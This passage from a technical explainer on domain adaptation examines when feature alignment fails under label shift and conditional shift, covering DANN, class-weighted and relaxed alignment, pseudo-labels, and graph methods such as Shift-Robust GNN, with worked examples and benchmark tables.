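where D_Y is the distance between the label distributions of the two sets and D_Z the distance between their feature distributions. The bound applies when D_Y is at least as large as D_Z. For positive rates of 0.5 and 0.9, the divergence between the label distributions is 0.147. With invariant features, D_Z is 0 and the bound is half of 0.147, or about 0.07. That is less than a fifth of the 0.4 that follows from simply comparing rates. Most of the loss occurs where the proof replaces the difference in rates,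 0.4, with the smaller divergence.

Both arguments extend to features that are only partly aligned. In the simpler argument, the joint error is at least 0.4 minus the largest difference between the two sets in how often Z falls in any region. If that difference is 0.1, the joint error is at least 0.3. Zhao and colleagues proved that their bound still applies when the two sets have separate encoders, as they do in some methods.

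Equal label proportions don't make alignment safe either. In the example with the reversed labels, half the cases in each set are positive, so both lower bounds are zero, but the joint error is 1.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

In 2019, Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect in three collections of digit images with different digit proportions: MNIST, USPS (digits from US mail) and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs). They reduced every image to 16 by 16 grey pixels and trained DANN, using a small network with two convolutional layers, on four pairs, each consisting of a biased set and a population.

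In all four, accuracy on the population rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the biased set's training images kept improving. To widen the difference in proportions, the researchers also removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and used the full USPS as the population. In another test they used only zeros and ones, with 70% of the zeros missing from the biased set. The decline was stronger in both of these tests.

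The networks are now only of historical interest, but the pattern is a practical problem. A developer with labels from the population could stop training at the peak. Without those labels, the developer would see the error on the biased set keep falling and the features in the two sets look more and more alike, and would naturally continue training.

The decline fits the lower bound, but these tests alone do not prove that the label proportions caused it, since the encoder could also have matched up the wrong classes for other reasons. To narrow down the explanation, Johansson and colleagues used MNIST as both the biased set and the population, then removed one digit after another from the population. DANN got steadily worse, even though plain training needs no adaptation here because the biased set covers everything in the population. They then kept DANN's features and trained a new classifier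 on them with labels from the population. It did almost as well as a network trained entirely on those labels, so the features had lost little information about the digits. The error arose because the original classifier, trained on the biased set, misclassified the population's features.

In the same test with MNIST-M as the population, DANN helped when the label proportions differed only slightly, but as they diverged further it eventually did no better than training on MNIST alone.

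### Aligning each class and reweighting the classes

One response is to align the features class by class, so that images of a 3 in one set resemble images of a 3 in the other, however common 3s are in each. This assumes that some representation Z exists for which P(Z|Y) is the same in both sets, instead of assuming that P(Y|X) is unchanged. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call this new assumption generalized label shift. If Z is the input itself, it is ordinary label shift, as in Town A, where selection for the back pain survey depended only on the label. The generalized version is more plausible for images, because a suitable encoder might extract the same outline from a digit in the mail and one in a street photograph, even though their pixels differ.

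Under this assumption, the penalty for unequal proportions disappears. A classifier has the same error rate within each class in both sets, so its overall error in either set can't exceed its error rate on the worst class. If it misclassifies at most 5% of any class in the biased set, its joint error is at most 10%, even if the proportions are 0.5 and 0.9.

Aligning each class directly requires labels from the population. Tachet des Combes and colleagues avoid this by estimating only the class proportions. Suppose the classifier is right about 90% of each class in the biased set, and predicts "positive" for 82% of the population. If it makes the same errors within each class there, the true positive share π must satisfy

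0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.82

so π = 0.9. Positive examples in the biased set then get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and negative ones a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. This is the calculation that recovered the rate of back pain in Town A, with the classifier's predictions in place of age groups. For more than two classes, the method solves a small quadratic program. The encoder then aligns the population's features with those of the weighted biased set, whose label proportions now match. Training alternates between updating the network and updating the weights.

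They compared DANN with this weighted version on digits, on VisDA (synthetic and real images) and on two sets of object pictures, Office-31 and Office-Home. They then repeated each test after discarding 70% of the examples in half of the biased set's classes. The table gives percentage accuracy in the population.

| Test | No adaptation | DANN | DANN, estimated class weights | DANN, true class weights |
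|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| Digits, imbalanced | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| VisDA | 48.4 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| VisDA, imbalanced | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Office-31 | 77.8 | 82.7 | 83.9 | 85.3 |
| Office-31, imbalanced | 75.7 | 76.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Office-Home | 56.4 | 59.6 | 62.3 | 64.7 |
| Office-Home, imbalanced | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

When the classes were fairly balanced, plain DANN clearly improved on no adaptation, and class weights added only 1 to 3 points. In the imbalanced tests, plain DANN gained almost nothing on the object pictures, and class weights restored most of the benefit. On the imbalanced digits, DANN's accuracy again fell during training, while the weighted version kept improving. This is better evidence that unequal proportions cause the decline, because little else differed between the two versions. Weighting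 the alignment helped much more than weighting the classification loss. With the true weights, accuracy on the imbalanced digits rose from 83.2% to 94.4% when only the alignment was weighted, but only to 84.5% when only the classification loss was.

All these figures are the best accuracy reached at any point in training, and a developer would need labels from the population to identify that point. The figures probably overstate plain DANN's performance the most, since it is the method whose accuracy declines as training continues.

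The weights can also settle on wrong values. Suppose training aligns the features before the weights have moved from their starting value of 1, and the classifier makes no errors on the biased set. Because the features are aligned, it then predicts "positive" for 50% of the population, the same share as in the biased set. The calculation above gives π = 0.5, so the weights stay at 1, although 90% of the population is positive. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved more generally that if the classifier makes no errors on the biased set and the features align perfectly under some set of weights, the estimate returns those weights, even if they are wrong. In their digit experiment, the estimated weights moved towards the true ones without reaching them.

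Even correct weights do not guarantee generalized label shift. In the example with the reversed labels, the method would find the true weights, which are all 1. The weighted features match perfectly, but every prediction in the population is still wrong. Tachet des Combes and colleagues rule this out with a clustering assumption, which requires that the feature space divide into one region for each class and that every case in both sets lie in the region for its own class. For the population, that is close to assuming that the classifier is already right.

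Class weights are also difficult to use when some classes are missing from the population. Examples from those classes should get a weight of zero, but the estimated weight is often slightly higher, so they continue to affect training. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Domain Adaptation via Importance Sampling-based Shift Correction*, therefore sample instead of weighting. They draw labelled examples from each class in the proportions expected in the population, so that few come from missing classes, and create new examples by blending pairs from the same class. They also align the features of each remaining class, so they too assume that an unchanged P(Z|Y) is achievable for those classes. They report better results than existing methods on standard benchmarks.

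### Requiring coverage instead of equality

Another reply weakens the alignment. A classifier with no errors on the biased set does not need the two distributions of Z to be equal. It needs the population's features to fall where the biased set has examples. Wu and colleagues therefore require only that

P_u(z) / P_b(z) ≤ 1 + β

for every z, where β is a number that the developer chooses. With β = 0 this is exact alignment. For positive rates of 0.5 and 0.9, a perfect classifier becomes possible once β reaches 0.9/0.5 − 1 = 0.8.

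One of their versions ranks the biased-set examples in each training batch by how much their features resemble the population's, then aligns the population with only the top 1/(1 + β) of them. With β = 0.8, that is the top 55.6%. If the batch has 50 positive and 50 negative cases from the biased set, the top 55.6% can hold all 50 positive cases and 5.6 negative ones, which is the population's ratio of nine to one.

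In the simulated test where DANN reached 59.1%, all five versions of relaxed alignment reached at least 99.5% with β = 4. With β = 0.5, which is below the necessary 0.8, some versions did well and others failed. Results also varied greatly between runs. The researchers also trained on MNIST with equal numbers of each digit and tested on USPS, with either all ten digits or only half of them. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the lowest and highest of six relaxed versions in the last column.

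| Digits in the population | No adaptation | DANN | Relaxed alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 74.3 | 50.0 | 71.6 to 81.0 |
| 5 to 9 | 59.5 | 28.2 | 48.7 to 67.5 |
| 0 to 9 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 72.3 to 82.0 |

If half the digits are missing from the population, exact alignment with a balanced biased set makes the classifier assign half the population to those digits, so its accuracy cannot exceed 50%. DANN got 50.0% in one such case and 28.2% in the other. Relaxed alignment avoided the largest drops in accuracy, but some versions still did worse than no adaptation. The best value of β differed between tests, and a developer without labels from the population has no direct way to choose it.

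A weaker requirement also permits more bad solutions. The encoder that reverses the labels satisfies it for every β, because exact alignment is a special case. Wu and colleagues therefore replace the assumption of an unchanged P(Y|X) with connectedness. Under this assumption, the population consists of clusters, all cases in a cluster share a label, and each cluster overlaps with cases in the biased set that have the same label. In their example, the biased set contains small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the population contains medium-sized and large ones. The medium-sized cats connect the large cats to the labelled cats in the biased set.

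Connectedness helps because a continuous encoder cannot split a connected cluster between separate regions of the feature space. Suppose the encoder places the labelled cats and dogs in two separate regions, and the population's features all fall in those regions. The medium-sized cats land in the cat region, so the large cats connected to them must land there too. Wu and colleagues proved that zero error on the biased set then implies zero error in the population. They also proved a version for imperfect data, in which the error on the biased set is multiplied by 1 + β. A larger β allows a greater difference in proportions but weakens the guarantee.

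In the example with the reversed labels, connectedness fails because the population's inputs lie between 1 and 2, while the biased set's inputs lie between −1 and 0, so the two ranges do not touch. Connectedness also fails for MNIST and MNIST-M if applied literally to the raw images, although alignment works well there. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not cover every case where adaptation succeeds, such as when the sets are completely separate.

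### Pseudo-labels

Many methods fill in the missing labels with the classifier's own predictions, called pseudo-labels. They can then align features class by class, estimate how common each class is in the population, or continue training on the new labels. These methods assume that the classifier is already right about most of the population and that its errors will not reinforce one another, instead of assuming that P(Y|X) is unchanged.

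The reasoning is circular because the developer wants class-wise alignment to improve a classifier that works poorly on the population, but the alignment uses the right classes only if the classifier already works well there. Wu and colleagues make this objection to two methods from 2018 that weight classes heuristically. Guo and colleagues describe one of these methods as averaging the classifier's predictions on the population to get its weights. Tachet des Combes and colleagues also doubt that weights from pseudo-labels are accurate even in simple settings.

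Pseudo-labels from a moderately good classifier can still mislead class-wise alignment. The classifier above labels 90% of each class correctly. In a group of 1,000 people, 900 of them positive, it would label 820 people positive, 810 of them correctly. It would label the other 180 negative, but 90 of those are positive. The equation in the previous example can correct the estimated positive share from 82% to 90%, but it cannot identify which of the 180 people have the wrong label. Class-wise alignment would therefore move the features of 90 positive people towards those of negative people in the biased set, and a classifier retrained on the result could make the same mistakes with more confidence.

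In the worst case, the errors could not be detected from the data. With the reversed labels, the classifier gives every case in the population the wrong pseudo-label. The features of each pseudo-class then exactly match those of the corresponding class in the biased set, so class-wise alignment looks perfect and retraining does not change the classifier.

Pseudo-labels can work when the initial classifier is accurate enough. In the same population, a classifier that correctly labels 99% of each class would label 108 people negative, only 9 of them wrongly. But the method depends on the classifier's accuracy in that population, which no one can measure without labels.

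*Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) applies class-wise alignment to counting people in crowds and cells in microscope images. In these tasks, the sets often differ in the very quantity being predicted, since one city's photographs may contain denser crowds than another's. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that aligning all the features can remove the cues to density that a counting model needs. They instead split each image into foreground, which contains the objects to count, and background, and align each part separately. The split comes from human annotations in the biased set and from the model's own predictions in the population.

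Liang and colleagues prove that if a share ε of the cases in each set is assigned to the wrong part, the alignment loss changes by at most 2Bε, where B is the largest possible loss for a single case. With 10% of cases misplaced and B equal to log 2, or 0.69, the loss is off by at most 0.14. This limits the error in the loss that the method minimises, but not the error in the counts, and they state that conditional alignment does not by itself guarantee a lower error in the population. In their analysis, conditional alignment helps if it brings the features within each part closer together without raising the best joint error there, which also depends on the population's labels.

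They also prove that under ideal class-wise alignment, when Z identifies the class, the features of the two sets remain as far apart as the class proportions are. If the positive rate is 0.5 in the biased set and 0.9 in the population, the best domain classifier would assign positive cases to the population and negative ones to the biased set. With equal numbers from each set, it would be right 70% of the time. DANN would train the encoder until that accuracy fell to 50%, which would introduce the 0.4 in joint error.

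One of the method's largest improvements came in a setting without pseudo-labels. With training images of crowds in only one kind of weather and test images from another, the method reduced an existing model's average counting error from 216.3 to 90.5 people per image. This version generates altered copies of the labelled images, uses the human annotations to sort image patches by crowd density, and encourages consistency between patches of the same density level. It does not split images into foreground and background. The result supports aligning like with like when the labels are known, but does not show how much of the gain would remain if a model had to guess them.

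## Debiasing graphs labelled in a biased way

In most of the tests so far, a case's input was only its own features. In a graph, the input also includes other cases. The nodes of a citation network, for example, are papers, and the edges are citations. Each paper has features, such as the words it contains, and a label, such as its topic. In node classification, a developer labels some of the nodes and trains a model to predict the labels of the rest. The developer often has the whole graph from the start, so unlabelled inputs from the population are easy to get.

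### How a layer mixes neighbours

A graph neural network computes a representation of each node in layers. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard design, one layer is

H^k = σ(Ã H^(k−1) θ^k)

Each row of H^(k−1) represents one node, and H^0 holds the original features. The network learns the matrix θ^k, and σ is a nonlinear function. Without Ã, this would be a layer of an ordinary neural network, which processes each case separately. Ã describes the edges. Its entry for two linked nodes i and j is 1/√(d_i d_j), where d_i is the number of neighbours of node i plus one, because each node also counts as its own neighbour.

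Suppose paper A has links to papers B and C, which have no other links. Then d is 3 for A and 2 for B and C. One feature is 1 if a paper contains the word "insulin" and 0 otherwise. B and C contain the word, but A does not. Multiplying by Ã changes A's value for this feature from 0 to 0/3 + 1/√6 + 1/√6 ≈ 0.82. If B and C had other neighbours, a second layer would also bring in those neighbours' features.

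If all the labelled nodes come from a few regions of the graph, both their features and their neighbourhoods may be unrepresentative. Zhu, Ponomareva and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shift-Robust GNNs* that multiplying by Ã can enlarge an existing shift in the features. When they added layers to a GCN, the difference between labelled and randomly chosen nodes became much larger.

### Where the bias comes from

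Zhu and colleagues describe several sources of such bias they met in practice. A company may use a fixed rule to decide which items to label. Analysts may choose items using their knowledge of the field, which tends to favour items with something in common. Labels may also arrive late, after the population has changed.

Random labelling is impractical for detecting spam. Typically fewer than one node in 100 is abusive, so 1,000 random labels would give fewer than ten examples of abuse. An investigator can find more by starting from a known spammer and checking the accounts linked to it, but the labelled accounts then come from a few clusters. Perozzi says in *Challenges Of Applying Graph Neural Networks* that YouTube detects malicious actors with Grale, a Google system that builds graphs by linking similar items.

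### Shift-Robust GNN step by step

Shift-Robust GNN, or SR-GNN, is the method that Zhu and colleagues propose. It starts with M labelled nodes, chosen in a biased way, and draws another M nodes at random from the unlabelled data. Both sets pass through the same network, which gives representations Z_b for the labelled nodes and Z_u for the random ones. For a network such as a GCN, training minimises

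(1/M) Σ ℓ(y_i, z_i) + λ d(Z_b, Z_u)

The first term is the usual loss on the labelled nodes. The second penalises the distance between the two sets of representations, so this method learns invariant representations, like the methods in the previous section.

The distance d is the central moment discrepancy. It compares the means of the two sets, then their variances, then higher central moments up to the fifth:

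d = ‖E(Z_b) − E(Z_u)‖ / (b − a) + Σ_{k=2..5} ‖c_k(Z_b) − c_k(Z_u)‖ / (b − a)^k

Here a and b are the lowest and highest values a hidden unit can take, and c_k is the average of (z − mean)^k. Suppose a network has one hidden unit with values between 0 and 1. Two labelled nodes have values 0.2 and 0.4, and two random nodes have values 0.2 and 0.8. The means differ by 0.2, the variances by 0.08 and the fourth central moments by 0.008. The odd central moments are zero in both sets, so d is the sum of these three differences, 0.288.

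The formula treats each hidden unit separately, so d can be zero even if two units always rise and fall together among the labelled nodes but vary independently in the rest of the graph.

Some graph networks need a different correction because they use the graph only after the last learnable layer. In APPNP, for example, a neural network first encodes each node's own features, and a fixed formula then averages the results over the graph. The averaging uses personalised PageRank, which scores each node's closeness to a starting node by roughly how often a random walk along the edges would visit it if the walk kept jumping back to the start. Because nothing after the encoder is learnable, a penalty on the encoder's output cannot correct the bias that this averaging introduces.

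For these models, SR-GNN weights the labelled nodes by kernel mean matching on each node's list of PageRank scores, which describes the node's position in the graph. It chooses a weight β_i for each labelled node so that the weighted positions resemble those of randomly chosen nodes. In the experiments, no weight can fall below 0.2. The weights within each class must also add up to the number of labelled nodes in that class, so they cannot correct the class proportions.

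The combined loss has both parts:

(1/M) Σ β_i ℓ(y_i, Φ(x_i, A)) + λ d(Z_b, Z_u)

Φ is the whole model and A is the matrix of edges. When the model is APPNP, Z is the output of the encoder, so the penalty addresses bias in the features and the weights address bias in the positions. Addressing them separately does not guarantee that features and positions occur in the right combinations. The penalty also does not include the weights, so even if d is zero, the features of the weighted nodes may differ from those of the random nodes.

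### The assumption and the sampler

SR-GNN relies on P(Y|Z) being the same for the labelled nodes as for the rest of the graph. Zhu and colleagues take this assumption from standard learning theory and, in the same sentence, conclude that "the main cause of distribution shift is the representation shift", meaning a difference in P(Z).

They do offer evidence that the difference in P(Z) matters. They drew 100 biased training sets from each of three citation networks and trained a GCN on each set. Predictions got worse as the central moment discrepancy grew. *Robust Graph Neural Networks* (Perozzi and Zhu, 2022) describes the correlation as strong for PubMed, a network of medical papers. But a more tightly clustered training set could both increase the discrepancy and change P(Y|Z), so the correlation does not show that reducing the discrepancy would restore accuracy.

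The biased training sets came from a sampler based on personalised PageRank. It picks a random paper as a seed, finds the papers with the highest scores for that seed, and adds the seed and any of them that share its label. It repeats this until each class has a preset number of papers. The bias therefore affects which papers represent a class, but not how many.

Keeping only neighbours with the seed's label makes selection depend on the label. If 70% of the papers around a seed share its topic, all the papers that enter the training set through that seed share it. Unless seeds from other classes fall in the same region, the labelled data will exaggerate how well a paper's position predicts its topic. That is conditional shift, so the experiment probably violates the method's own assumption. (The paper's pseudocode leaves out the same-label condition, but the description in the text includes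 it.)

### The results

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on Cora (2,708 papers in seven classes), Citeseer (3,327 in six) and PubMed (19,717 in three). The table gives micro-F1, which for tasks like these equals the percentage of test papers classified correctly.

| Model and training labels | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, unbiased | 80.8 | 70.3 | 79.8 |
| GCN, biased | 67.6 | 62.7 | 60.6 |
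| APPNP, biased | 71.3 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| APPNP with weights only, biased | 72.0 | 66.1 | 66.4 |
| APPNP with penalty only, biased | 72.1 | 63.9 | 69.4 |
| APPNP with both (SR-GNN), biased | 73.5 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

On PubMed, biased labels lowered the GCN's score by 19.2 points. SR-GNN scored 8.5 points below the unbiased GCN, so it recovered 56% of the loss. On Cora it recovered 45%. Zhu and colleagues summarise the recovery as at least 40%.

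However, part of this improvement came from replacing the GCN with APPNP, which did better on biased labels even without any correction. The switch accounts for 2.8 of the 10.7 points gained on PubMed and 3.7 of the 5.9 gained on Cora. On Cora, the remaining 2.2 points are less than the standard deviation between runs (3.3 for SR-GNN and 4.1 for APPNP).

A fairer comparison uses the same model with and without the penalty. Adding it to a GCN raised the score from 60.6 to 67.0 on PubMed, recovering a third of the loss, and from 67.6 to 69.6 on Cora, recovering 15%. Applying the weights to DGI, which learns representations without labels, recovered between 20% and 39% of its loss on the three graphs.

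In separate runs, they replaced the penalty with DANN's domain classifier. On PubMed, a GCN scored 59.2 without correction, 64.8 with DANN and 67.5 with the central moment discrepancy. They chose λ for this comparison using the standard split's labelled validation papers, which the biased sampler had not selected, so a developer with only biased labels could not choose it this way.

Biased labels reduced accuracy less on two larger graphs. With 1% of the nodes labelled, they lowered a GCN's accuracy from 66.0% to 59.3% on ogb-arxiv, a network of 169,343 computer science papers, and SR-GNN reached 61.6%. On a graph of Reddit posts, the GCN's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 89.7%, and SR-GNN reached 91.5%.

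### What the remaining gap can mean

Conditional shift is one possible cause of the 8.5-point gap that remains on PubMed. The sampler probably creates this shift, and neither the penalty nor the weights can correct it. Zhu and other researchers analysed conditional shift on graphs directly in 2023.

Imperfect alignment is another possible cause. The penalty is only one part of the loss, so training may stop with some distance left between the two sets. Five moments of each unit also do not fully describe a distribution. Finally, the lower limit on the weights prevents the method from giving almost no weight to a very unrepresentative paper.

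Even with perfect alignment and an unchanged P(Y|Z), the model would probably learn less from clustered labels than from scattered ones. Papers in one cluster share many of their neighbours, so 20 of them contain less information than 20 papers from across the graph. *Exploring Topological Bias in Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which studies graphs with several types of node, found that accuracy varied less between nodes when labels were denser. It attributes this to the shorter distance from a node to the nearest label. When all the labels are in a few clusters, many nodes are far from any of them.

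*Towards Label Position Bias in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) tests SR-GNN on a sparsely labelled version of Cora. SR-GNN reached 70.8% accuracy, about the same as a plain GCN (70.7%) and below APPNP (75.9%). APPNP combined with a method designed to reduce the effect of the labels' positions reached 77.2%. Aligning features, as SR-GNN does, may therefore do little to reduce this effect.

Finally, the score with unbiased labels comes from a GCN, while the corrected score comes from APPNP. Zhu and colleagues do not report APPNP's score with unbiased labels on these networks, so the method's true shortfall could be larger or smaller than 8.5 points. The gap therefore cannot be used to estimate conditional shift.

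### Decorrelating features when the population is unknown

SR-GNN needs a random sample of the nodes on which the model will be used, so it cannot work if those nodes do not exist yet. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Graph Neural Networks with Agnostic Label Selection Bias*, instead try to make the model rely on features whose relation to the label will hold anywhere.

One example is a network of scientists in which most of the labelled machine learning researchers collaborate with computer vision researchers. A model may learn that anyone who works with computer vision researchers is in machine learning. It will then probably misclassify a machine learning researcher who works only with other machine learning researchers.

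Fan and colleagues assume that the learned features consist of stable ones, S, and unstable ones, V. They also assume that V gives no further information about the expected label once S is known, and that the relation between S and the label is the same in training and testing. These assumptions imply that the expected label given all the features is the same in training and testing, so the method also assumes no conditional shift in this sense.

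The bias analysed here comes from a model that is too simple. Suppose the outcome depends on S partly through a curve the model cannot represent. If V correlates with the missing part of the curve among the labelled nodes, the model will use V as a substitute, which fails when the correlation changes. If the model could represent the whole curve, V would get a coefficient of zero without any correction, just as a correctly specified model needs no importance weights.

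The remedy is to weight the labelled nodes so that their features are uncorrelated. For features j and k of n labelled nodes, the weighted covariance is

(1/n) Σ w_i H_ij H_ik − [(1/n) Σ w_i H_ij] × [(1/n) Σ w_i H_ik]

and the method looks for weights that make the squares of these covariances small for all pairs. Suppose two yes-or-no features are both present in 40 of 100 labelled nodes and both absent in 40, while 10 nodes have only the first and 10 have only the second. A weight of 0.625 for the 80 nodes where the features agree and 2.5 for the other 20 makes each combination count as 25 nodes, so the correlation disappears. The effective sample size falls from 100 to 64.

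These weights are not meant to make the labelled nodes resemble the population. If the two features are correlated in the population, the weights make the sample less representative.

Removing every correlation between features is impossible with few labels. Fan and colleagues used 20 labelled papers per class, or 60 in total on PubMed, while the 32 hidden units in their GCN form 496 pairs. The main version of their method therefore prioritizes pairs of features that strongly affect the classifier's output. It reduced the correlations in all three citation networks but did not eliminate them.

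The biased training sets were created by comparing each paper's topic with those of its neighbours. Under the heaviest bias, a paper with an above-average share of neighbours on other topics was selected with probability 0.9, and any other paper with probability 0.1. This is nearly the opposite of the PageRank sampler, which favours papers that share their neighbours' topics.

This selection also changes the relation between inputs and labels. Suppose 80% of the papers whose neighbours are all about databases are about databases themselves. Among the selected papers with such neighbours, the share is only 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 31%. Decorrelation cannot restore the 80%, because two papers with the same features affect the covariances equally, whatever their labels. It can help only by making the model rely less on the neighbours and more on something stable, such as the paper's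 own words.

With the heaviest bias, the weights raised a GCN's accuracy from 74.2% to 75.6% on Cora, from 55.5% to 65.0% on Citeseer and from 72.5% to 75.4% on PubMed. The gain on Citeseer was large partly because the GCN did so badly there without the weights. A graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much each neighbour should count, reached 64.8% on the same data without the weights and 66.3% with them.

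Zhang, Kuang and colleagues (2021) also use no sample from the population in *Stable Prediction on Graphs with Agnostic Distribution Shift*. They draw several biased training sets from the labelled data, rather than decorrelating features, and learn for each set how much weight every neighbour should get. One penalty pulls the main model's neighbour weights towards those learned from the other sets, so that neighbours that matter in only some sets lose influence. Another keeps the model's loss similar across the sets. Someone still has to choose how to bias these sets, and the method may not help if the population differs in some other way.

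They compared methods by average accuracy across test sets with different class proportions, and by how much accuracy varied between those sets. Their method had the highest average and the least variation, but it lost some accuracy when the test set resembled the training set. On Citeseer, a GAT with the weights of Fan and colleagues was less consistent than ordinary graph networks. They selected papers by class, whereas Fan and colleagues had selected them by disagreement with their neighbours, so a benefit under one kind of selection may not carry over to another.

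### Later comparisons

The decorrelation method did better in *Causality and Independence Enhancement for Biased Node Classification* (2023), which selected nodes by their disagreement with neighbours. Combined with a GAT, it was the best existing method in seven of nine biased settings on the three citation networks. Under the heaviest bias on Cora, its accuracy was 75.8%, against 73.4% for APPNP. The paper's new method, which separates features it treats as causal from the rest, was more accurate still.

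Researchers have continued to use the PageRank sampler. *Freeze, Prompt, and Adapt* (2025) lists personalised PageRank among the standard ways to create a shift between nodes, and *Control the GNN* (2024) uses Zhu and colleagues' sampler to test a different correction. But scores from different papers are not comparable. SGC, a simplified GCN, scored 61.8 on PubMed in the 2021 experiments and 50.7 in the 2024 ones. That difference is larger than the one most of the corrections make.

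*CGRL* (2026) compares SR-GNN with ordinary training, DANN and several newer methods. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the GCN-based versions. The last column shows the paper's own method, which draws nodes of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.

| What differs between training and test nodes | Ordinary training | DANN | SR-GNN | CGRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora: number of links | 55.8 | 56.1 | 57.1 | 59.7 |
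| Cora: words used | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.5 | 69.0 |
| CBAS: node colour | 78.6 | 77.6 | 73.8 | 83.1 |
| WebKB: university | 16.1 | 15.1 | 16.4 | 23.0 |
| Arxiv: papers from 2018 to 2020 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 59.5 |

SR-GNN was within about a point and a half of ordinary training in four of these five tests and almost five points worse in the other. In a test on Cora with synthetic features, it raised accuracy from 74.3% to 81.9%, though CGRL reached 99.1%. None of these tests involves labels clustered in a few regions, the problem SR-GNN was designed for, and the comparison does not include a decorrelation method.

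The small gain on the Arxiv papers agrees with an earlier finding. *Shift-Robust Node Classification via Graph Clustering Co-Training* (Zhu, 2022), which has the same first author as the SR-GNN paper, reports that existing domain adaptation methods barely improved accuracy on graphs that change over time, and sometimes reduced it.

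## When the relation between neighbours and labels changes

Aligning representations on a graph works only if P(Y|Z) is the same in the biased set and the population. A graph neural network computes Z partly from a node's neighbours, so a change in which nodes are linked can change P(Y|Z), even if each node's own features relate to its label as before. For example, fraudulent accounts might link mainly to one another on one platform and mainly to their victims on another.

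### The block model

Researchers often study this problem with the contextual stochastic block model, which generates random graphs. Each node belongs to class +1 or class −1 with equal probability. Two nodes are linked with probability p if they belong to the same class and q if they don't. Each node's feature is normally distributed, with mean +m in class +1 and −m in class −1.

Suppose a network represents each node by the average of its neighbours' features. In a graph with n nodes, a node in class +1 has about pn/2 neighbours from its own class and qn/2 from the other. The expected average is therefore

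m × p/(p + q) − m × q/(p + q) = m(p − q)/(p + q)

For a node in class −1, the mean is the same number with a minus sign. If p is four times q, 80% of links join nodes of the same class, and the class means move from ±m to ±0.6m.

Averaging brings the two means closer together, but it also reduces noise, which usually matters more. Suppose m and the standard deviation of the noise are both 1, and every node has exactly ten neighbours, eight of them from its own class. The noise in the average then has a standard deviation of 0.32. The sign of the average predicts the class correctly for 97% of nodes, compared with 84% for the sign of the node's own feature.

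If p equals q, both means are zero and the neighbours carry no information about the class. If p is smaller than q, the means change sign.

### Two graphs with swapped labels

That last case gives an exact counterexample to alignment. The calculation does not come from any of the papers discussed here. Let the ratio of p to q be 4:1 in the biased graph and 1:4 in the population's graph, with p in each graph equal to q in the other. The network averages over a node's neighbours, excluding the node itself.

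| | Biased graph | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of own feature, class +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Mean of own feature, class −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean of neighbours' average, class +1 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Mean of neighbours' average, class −1 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Accuracy using the node's own feature | 84% | 84% |
| Accuracy using the neighbours' average | 97% | 3% |

Features and labels have the same joint distribution in both graphs. The representations also have the same marginal distribution, with half centred on +0.6 and half on −0.6. But the labels of the two halves are swapped between the graphs, so a classifier trained on the biased graph misclassifies almost every node in the population.

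The accuracies assume that every node has ten neighbours in fixed proportions. In the block model these numbers vary from node to node, but the swap is still exact. A +1 node in the biased graph and a −1 node in the population are equally likely to link to any given +1 node, and equally likely to link to any given −1 node. Their neighbourhoods therefore have the same distribution, and the classifier's accuracies in the two graphs add up to 100%.

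A penalty on the difference between the two distributions of Z is zero before training starts, so it cannot improve anything. In Zhao and colleagues' example of reversed labels, the encoder had to treat the two sets differently to produce this outcome, but here the same simple average produces it because the graphs differ.

Standard graph convolutions include the node itself, so the distributions no longer match exactly, but the relation to the labels is still reversed. If the node counts as an eleventh neighbour, the class means are ±0.64 in the biased graph and ∓0.45 in the population, and accuracy in the population is still 7%.

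Unlike the two towns with identical survey data, these two graphs can be told apart without labels. The product of two linked nodes' features averages +0.6 in the biased graph and −0.6 in the population. A developer who assumes that features relate to labels in the same way in both graphs could infer that links in the population join opposite classes. Averaging over the neighbours and comparing only the results discards that information.

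### How graph convolution affects conditional shift

*Explaining and Adapting Graph Conditional Shift* (Zhu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) uses the block model to calculate when averaging creates or enlarges conditional shift. Its first author, Qi Zhu, also led the work on Shift-Robust GNN, which assumes no conditional shift.

They measure conditional shift as the share of nodes in the population whose more likely label differs from the one given by P(Y|X) or P(Y|Z) in the biased graph. The theorem covers two equally common classes, normally distributed features, one graph convolution and a linear classifier. In the population, the feature means of both classes may shift by −δm, from m and −m to (1 − δ)m and −(1 + δ)m. The proof assumes that each node has D neighbours, with the classes in exactly the expected proportions.

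Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and let r be (p − q)/(p + q) in the population's graph. With noise of standard deviation 1, and δ smaller than r, the conditional shift is

Own features: ½ [Φ((1 + δ)m) − Φ((1 − δ)m)]

After averaging: ½ [Φ(√D (r + δ)m) − Φ(√D (r − δ)m)]

The factor √D appears because averaging D neighbours reduces the noise by that factor, so the same movement of the means is larger relative to the noise. But averaging also changes the distance between the classes relative to the noise, so the total effect can be in either direction. These are the values for m = 1 and D = 10.

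| Link ratio in the population | δ | Shift in own features | Shift after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:1 | 0.1 | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| 4:1 | 0.5 | 12.1% | 18.8% |
| 2:1 | 0.1 | 2.4% | 7.2% |

When links mostly join nodes of the same class, averaging slightly reduces a small shift but enlarges a bigger one. It enlarges even the small shift when links are more mixed. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' statement that amplifying a shift in features can "potentially" increase conditional shift.

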